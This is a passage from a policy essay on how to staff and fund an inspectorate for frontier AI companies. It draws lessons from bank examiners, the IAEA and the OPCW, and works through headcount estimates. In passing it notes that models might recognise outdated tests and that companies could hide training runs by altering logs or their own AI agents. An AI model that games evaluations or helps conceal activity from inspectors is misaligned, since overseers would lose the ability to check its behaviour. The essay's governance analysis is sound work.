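Bank examiners may not own shares in the banks they examine, and the law restricts loans from those banks. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaces the lead examiner at a large bank about every five years. Senior examiners must wait a year before they take a job at a bank they have recently supervised. Congress introduced that cooling-off period in 2004, after a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington. A Senate subcommittee had found that the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs seemed to have become more of an advocate for the bank than an independent regulator before he went to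 work there.

Examiners can also grow too close to a bank without changing jobs. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the New York Fed's failings before the financial crisis and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. One employee reported seeing the capture within three weeks of starting work. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings with colleagues before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

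If examiners can start to see things the bank's way within weeks, a five-year limit comes far too late. Examiners depend every day on the bank's staff for explanations and documents, and the staff usually know more than the examiners do. Regular review by colleagues who work elsewhere would probably do more to correct this than faster rotation, which also makes the regulator lose knowledge of the bank.

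### Where the staffing rules differ

| Body | Inspectors | Who employs them | Who pays | Training | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Over 275 for about 1,370 sites | The agency | Member states | Six months | Normally seven years' total service |
| OPCW | About 100 | The organisation | Member states | 12 to 14 weeks | Seven years' total service |
| INF Treaty | Up to 30 at each plant | The inspecting government | The inspecting government | – | – |
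| UNSCOM | About 160 experts | Mostly governments | Mostly governments | – | – |
| UNMOVIC | About 270 | The UN | Iraqi oil exports | One month | – |
| US nuclear plants | Two at each plant | The NRC | Mostly fees from licence holders | Courses and a practical assessment | Ten years at one plant |
| Large US banks | About 105 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 | The OCC and the Federal Reserve | At the OCC, mostly fees from banks | – | About five years at one bank for the OCC's lead examiner |

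An NRC inspector who reaches the time limit at one plant can move to another, so the NRC keeps her skills, but an OPCW inspector who reaches the limit has to leave the organisation. The OPCW's rule also does little to prevent inspectors from becoming too familiar with a site, because they visit many sites and don't live near any of them. An inspectorate short of specialists would do better to limit their time at each site than their total time on staff.

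The international bodies let states reject individual inspectors, because states can refuse to join a treaty and few would sign one that gave them no say over who came. Nuclear plants and national banks in the United States have no such right, because they must accept the regulator's inspectors as a condition of their licence.

The number of inspectors per site varies most, from one IAEA inspector for every five sites to more than 100 examiners at a single bank. This is partly because of the bank's size and partly because of the kind of question inspectors have to answer. An IAEA inspector can weigh a container of uranium, seal it and leave, whereas a bank examiner has to judge whether a trading strategy is sound and whether managers understand its risks, and the answer may change whenever the traders try something new.

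## Staffing an AI inspectorate on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most often cited model in proposals for international AI oversight, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Inspectors on that model would have a right of entry, which no outside evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has today. Such an inspectorate would have to recruit from a field in which probably only 100 to 200 people could do the hardest part of the work.

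### Who would employ the inspectors

The most intrusive plan is Whole-Lab Inspection, under which the United States and China would each send inspectors into the other's frontier AI companies to check that both are keeping an agreement to slow down. AI Frontiers published it as a guest commentary, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, in August 2026, a week after more than a thousand AI company employees asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. The inspectors would work beside company staff and in the data centres. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but not change anything. They would see about as much as the company's own head of information security.

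According to the commentary, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so a company would mainly have to let inspectors see these records. If the agreement banned AI systems from designing their successors unaided, inspectors could sort the company's computing jobs by size, ask what the largest ones were for, and check how long agents had worked without supervision. If it limited post-training, the later training that sharpens a model's skills and behaviour, they could compare the model's abilities before and after that training.

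The inspectors would come from the two countries and presumably work for their governments, as they did under the INF Treaty. The commentary doesn't discuss who would nominate them or whether a host could reject an individual inspector. It considers only a country refusing access altogether, in which case the other could slow its rival's progress through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Those measures would be far too severe for a dispute about one inspector. The OPCW's rule, under which a state can object to inspectors only in advance, would suit such disputes much better.

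The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, lists human auditors as one of four ways to check what AI developers do. The others are software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that can provide evidence of how it has been used, and protection for whistleblowers. The brief describes a system in which a developer would notify its government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The firm supplying the computing power would confirm the notice before letting the training start.

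The Board does not specify who would employ human inspectors, and it sets no rules for nominating or refusing them. It finds hardware checks particularly attractive where rivals can't agree on an auditor they all trust. But experts disagree about whether such checks are feasible, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Governments that wanted to verify an agreement soon would therefore still need human inspectors.

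In a June 2026 essay for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international organisation modelled on the OPCW, with its own inspectors. Most of the monitoring would be remote and continuous, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and any information companies chose to share. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites, and additional visits when the data looked unusual or a member state asked.

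An anomaly in the computing data would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes challenge inspections on request, as under the chemical weapons treaty. The automatic version looks better, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states tend not to request inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally.

The essay leaves the new body's staffing rules for later work. If the body copied the OPCW, it would advertise its posts and choose its own recruits, and member states could object to them only in advance. It would be better off without the OPCW's seven-year limit on service.

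### A calculation of the staff needed

None of the three proposals includes a headcount, but a simple formula gives a rough one:

staff = (companies × teams per company × people per team × cover factor) + central analysts

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier AI companies at roughly five, so planning for six leaves room for a newcomer. METR placed six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research planned the same number for OpenAI. A team of six at each of six companies makes 36 posts.

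The cover factor is the number of people needed to keep one post filled all year. Out of 260 weekdays, an inspector might be away for 35 days of leave and public holidays, 5 days of illness and 20 days of training. That leaves 200 working days, so each post needs 1.3 people. If inspectors change companies every three years and spend three months working beside their successors, the factor rises to 1.4. If they also stay for seven years and spend the first six months in training, as at the IAEA, it rises to about 1.5. At that factor, the 36 posts need 54 inspectors.

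Central analysts would build tests, run the inspectorate's computers, protect its secrets and compare findings across companies. The IAEA has about two support staff for every inspector. An AI inspectorate wouldn't need to maintain seals or analyse uranium samples, so one analyst for every two inspectors is a reasonable guess. That adds 27 people, for a total of 81.

Accountants, lawyers and conventional security engineers could fill many of these posts. If half of the staff must be frontier AI specialists, the inspectorate would need about 41 of them.

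| Arrangement | Posts | Inspectors | Central analysts | Total staff | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 companies, one four-month audit a year | 12 | 18 | 9 | 27 | 14 |
| 6 companies, one permanent team each | 36 | 54 | 27 | 81 | 41 |
| 6 companies, a permanent team plus a yearly four-month audit | 48 | 72 | 36 | 108 | 54 |
| 6 companies, four permanent teams each | 144 | 216 | 108 | 324 | 162 |
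| 12 companies in two countries, one team each | 72 | 108 | 54 | 162 | 81 |
| 12 companies in two countries, four teams each | 288 | 432 | 216 | 648 | 324 |
| 12 companies, four teams from each country at every company | 576 | 864 | 432 | 1,296 | 648 |

The number of teams needed depends on how often they visit and how many risks they cover. A team that spends four months on an audit can visit three companies a year, so yearly audits of six companies need two teams. The Massachusetts proposal would require an evaluation every 120 days as well as a yearly audit. If each evaluation and each audit took four months, every company would need one team all year for the evaluations and a third of another team's time for the audit.

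Four teams per company would allow one each for loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons and the security of model weights. This choice adds more to the total than any other in the calculation for a single country, but it is hard to avoid if the inspectors are to judge all four subjects well, because a biologist, for example, can't stand in for someone who studies whether models deceive their developers.

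The international rows assume that China has as many companies to inspect as the United States. With one team at each company, the United States and China would each need to supply 81 people to inspect the other's companies. The largest figure applies if both countries want their own specialists at every company, including those at home. A single international inspectorate could cover the same companies and risks with half as many people, which is a good practical argument for the Uppsala model if the two governments could trust it.

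Teams of six may also be too small. Stein and colleagues assume some tests could need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. Four teams of twelve at each of six companies would require 648 people, instead of 324 with teams of six.

### Comparing the result with the people available

An estimated 50 to 380 specialists worldwide are qualified, and even 50 would be enough for yearly audits. A permanent team at each of six companies would need 41 specialists, which is possible even if only 50 exist but would take most of them. Four teams per company would need 162, about as many as are likely to exist. An inspectorate of that size would have to hire nearly everyone suitable at METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes, leaving almost nobody to develop the next tests.

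Covering 12 companies with four teams each would take 324 specialists, close to the top of the range. Sending teams from both countries to every company would take far more than the high case allows. The supply estimate probably misses many Chinese researchers, so China might have less trouble finding its share. But national teams can't recruit freely across borders, so a British or Canadian expert who counts towards the world's supply might be ineligible for an American team.

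Stein and colleagues reached their figure of hundreds of public employees by scaling the staffing of regulators in other American industries to the AI industry's 2024 revenue of about $25 billion. Four teams per company gives a similar result, but the agreement is only modest support because both calculations depend on rough assumptions. Scaling by revenue could also mislead if the industry's revenue grows much faster than the number of companies that need inspecting.

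The European figures are lower. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal for 100 full-time staff in the European AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. The 100 safety staff would be roughly enough for a permanent team and a yearly audit at each company, if the unit did nothing else.

Watching data centres around the clock would take many more people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require AI chips to stay switched off wherever existing methods couldn't rule out their use for banned work. On-site inspectors or another approved method would confirm that the chips were off. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 200 eight-hour days covers 1,600 of them. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all times therefore takes 11 people per site, or 220 for 20 data centres.

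Few of those 220 would need to understand machine learning, and equipment could replace many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the fences and cameras already at data centres would probably be enough to control what enters and leaves if both sides could monitor them. It cites START, the US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as a precedent and estimates that such monitoring would be feasible in under two years.

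AI tools could also reduce the number of inspectors, and Whole-Lab Inspection relies on them to search company records. But the tools are expensive. According to Hall and Thompson, the Hugging Face investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing credit in an investigation that included only six days at OpenAI. A permanent team that read logs at that daily rate for 200 days a year would use about $13 million of credit, several times its payroll. Routine inspections should involve much less reading, but even a tenth of that rate would cost more than $1 million a year for each company.

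### Counting chips instead of uranium

The IAEA's safeguards centre on accounting for nuclear material, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, and its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that AI capabilities have no such physical measure, and warns that an agency copied from the IAEA would have its "institutional form without its epistemic foundation". A trained model is also a large file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so the theft would leave no gap in the accounts and no broken seal.

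Supporters of inspections reply that inspectors can count chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that frontier AI needs enormous computing power, that large data centres are easy to detect, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. AI Frontiers suggests comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips each country has declared, then checking satellite images and electricity use for signs of undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors also check a data centre's design, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, to make sure it has no hidden rooms full of chips.

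This is a good but incomplete way to tell whether a country is secretly training a large model, since satellites may miss well-hidden data centres and developers can rent computing power in countries outside the agreement. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so someone could use a stolen copy at a site too small for anyone to inspect.

Chip counts are much less useful for judging what happens at a declared site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve gas with no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An OPCW inspector can check whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which no instrument can measure. The nuclear comparison therefore works fairly well for data centres but badly for the models inside them. An inspectorate would need technicians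 for the chips and scarce AI specialists for the models.

### Finding inspectors who know as much as the companies

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, several times what IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn. Most people who understand how to train a frontier model therefore already work for the companies, and an inspectorate paying normal international salaries would struggle to hire them.

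Supporters of Whole-Lab Inspection would probably answer that inspectors don't need to be as good as the researchers they watch, because they can use the company's own monitoring systems and question its employees. This is true for simple checks. Someone with moderate technical knowledge can find the largest training run in a log and see that nobody declared it. The argument is less convincing for the proposal's finer rules, such as allowing research on safety but not on capabilities. The same experiment may serve both purposes, and a researcher who wanted to pass off capabilities research as safety research would know more about it than the inspector.

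Stein and colleagues suggest a single team of government officials, outside experts appointed by the government and senior people from the audited company. They also propose a pool of outside experts with contracts agreed beforehand, which would be useful for rare specialties that an inspectorate needs for only a few weeks a year. The company's people could explain how its systems work, but they shouldn't help decide whether those systems are safe.

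Higher pay would help more than either measure. If an inspectorate needed only 41 AI specialists and paid each $250,000 more than a normal public salary, the extra cost would be about $10 million a year. That is more than a small agency can afford but very little for a government that considers the risk serious.

### The risk that inspectors carry secrets to rivals

An inspector with access to a company's code and messages could learn things worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Industries have blocked inspections for this reason before. In the 1990s, American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against a plan to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

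AI Frontiers replies that the companies' secrets are already leaking. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on company Slack, while foreign governments can bribe staff or break into networks. But these leaks are partial and slow. An inspector who could read every repository might learn in a week what a spy would need years to collect, and the company with the better methods would lose more from the exchange.

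A better defence of the plan is that stolen methods would be less useful during a slowdown, as long as inspectors kept both countries from running large unapproved training runs. But if the agreement collapsed, each side would keep everything it had learned and could then use it. A government that expected a collapse might even join to learn the other's secrets. This worry is plausible, since American intelligence used the UN inspectorate in Iraq as cover.

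Technical measures could limit what inspectors learn. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run an agreed test on a model without either seeing the other's private data. The Board warns that this might not withstand a determined state. It also suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. At the most sensitive sites, the draft superintelligence treaty would give foreign inspectors less physical access and use more automatic checks.

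All these measures limit what inspectors see, which can cause them to miss problems. It would make sense to base each inspector's access on what they are checking. A foreign inspector checking the size of a training run doesn't need to read the code, while a domestic inspector judging a model's behaviour may need to.

### Methods that go out of date

The OPCW still largely follows inspection procedures from 1997, because chemical weapons have changed little since then. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. Treaty members could take longer than that to negotiate a single revision. By then, models might recognise the old tests or have dangerous abilities the tests never covered.

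Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on remote monitoring and revise the inspection procedures continuously. Electricity and chip data should stay useful for longer than any particular test of a model. Under Whole-Lab Inspection, inspectors would read the company's monitoring systems, which it has its own reasons to keep current. The slowdown the inspectors were enforcing would also give them more time to catch up.

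Neither answer helps much with testing the models themselves. A treaty could make revision easier by fixing only the inspectors' rights, such as entry, interviews and access to logs, and leaving the choice of tests to the inspectorate. The central analysts could then update the tests without governments renegotiating the treaty. This would also help recruitment, because an inspectorate needs some active researchers, and they will be reluctant to join if the job consists of applying outdated tests.

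### A phased build-up

No government could hire a full inspectorate at once, but it could start with whatever staff it can find. An international inspectorate would take much longer to set up. The IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

Yearly audits of six companies would be a sensible start for the United States. They would take about 27 people, costing just under $7 million at $250,000 each. That would fit within the federal evaluation centre's $10 million budget but leave very little for computing or its other duties.

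The transition that Representative Sara Jacobs described to Irwin would fit this stage. Her bill would eventually rely on independent verification organisations, but would "in the meantime, have the government do some of that". On November 19, 2026, Jacobs and two colleagues published an outline of the bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The bill's full text had not yet appeared.

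Irwin reports that most people working on verification organisations in the United States consider the government too bureaucratic for the job and expect politics to interfere with its staffing and funding. The federal centre's loss of staff supports this view, but the British institute shows that a government can build a capable team if it pays for one. The Institute for Security and Technology also argues that, with only about five companies to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. A federal draft that the Cato Institute analysed in June would create a mixed system, in which the centre would test models itself and manage the licensed auditors, with a budget of $100 million a year.

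The next stage would put a permanent team in each company. How soon this could happen depends on training. If a third of the inspectors each train three newcomers for a year, and nobody leaves, the number of inspectors doubles every year. An inspectorate that started with 18 would pass the 54 it needs for this stage during the second year, and the 216 it needs for four teams per company during the fourth. Resignations would slow this growth. The inspectorate could grow faster by hiring experienced people from METR or Apollo Research, but that would weaken the private groups that are supposed to take over some of the work later.

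Private auditors could gradually take over the less sensitive work that Stein and colleagues would leave to them. The same study found that in industries such as aviation and health care, public bodies learned from continued access to companies and wrote more standardised guidelines, and private auditors then did more of the work. A reasonable rule would be to hand over a task only once it has a written standard and at least two accredited groups with no ties to the company can do it. With only one such group, the government couldn't replace it if its work was poor.

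International inspections should probably start while the national system is still growing, because governments will need years to agree on them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leaves trial inspections of data centres until the fifth phase of its plan and would restrict them to the largest clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections possible with today's technology, although they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The United States and China could each open one data centre to six of the other's inspectors. This would require only 18 people across both countries, including cover staff, and both governments would learn much about what their companies could tolerate.

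American, Chinese and European researchers jointly describe some existing groundwork for such a trial in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They see room for cooperation but caution that the available methods vary in maturity and that any arrangement acceptable to both sides will need more research and testing.

### Keeping the companies from running the inspectorate

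An inspectorate with a legal right of entry could still depend on the companies it inspects, because they would know more than its inspectors, hold most of the evidence and offer the best-paid jobs to inspectors who left. The rules on appointments, money and evidence matter more to its independence than whether its staff are public or private.

The inspectorate should choose its own inspectors. A company could object to an inspector in advance, for example because she owned shares in a rival, but the inspectorate would decide whether the objection was valid. Companies should fund the inspectorate through compulsory fees set by law, as nuclear plant owners do, so that none of them could cut the budget after a bad report.

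Companies also shouldn't help govern the inspectorate. The AI Evaluator Forum asks that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, and the same condition would suit a public body. This could conflict with the Uppsala proposal, which takes the OPCW as its model partly because of how the OPCW involves industry. Companies' technical advice would be valuable, particularly on how to inspect a data centre without disrupting it. They could give it through an advisory committee with no vote on appointments, budgets or findings.

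The inspectors proposed in Whole-Lab Inspection would rely on monitoring systems that the companies run, and might use the companies' own AI agents to search the records. A company could hide a training run by leaving it out of the logs or adjusting the agents. Inspectors should therefore take regular copies of the logs, compare them with separate measurements of electricity and chip use, and search them with a model that the inspected company didn't make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects international inspectors to install their own cameras in data centres instead of relying on the operator's, and the same reasoning applies to software.

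Former inspectors are harder to control. Some will want to join a frontier AI company, and a permanent ban would put off many good candidates. The inspectorate could instead pay departing inspectors not to work for frontier companies for a year. If a seventh of 54 inspectors left each year and each leaver received $250,000, the payments would cost about $2 million a year. That is cheap compared with the value of what they know, and the year's wait would also make inspectors less eager to please a possible employer.

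The law must also settle what happens when the inspectorate misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed American framework under which the federal centre would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if it missed the deadline. Companies would then benefit from an understaffed inspectorate and have a reason to lobby against its budget. If they had to wait for the evaluation, they would have a reason to want the inspectorate well staffed, but a slow agency could delay a harmless model for months. As a compromise, the law could let the inspectorate extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, if it published its reasons.
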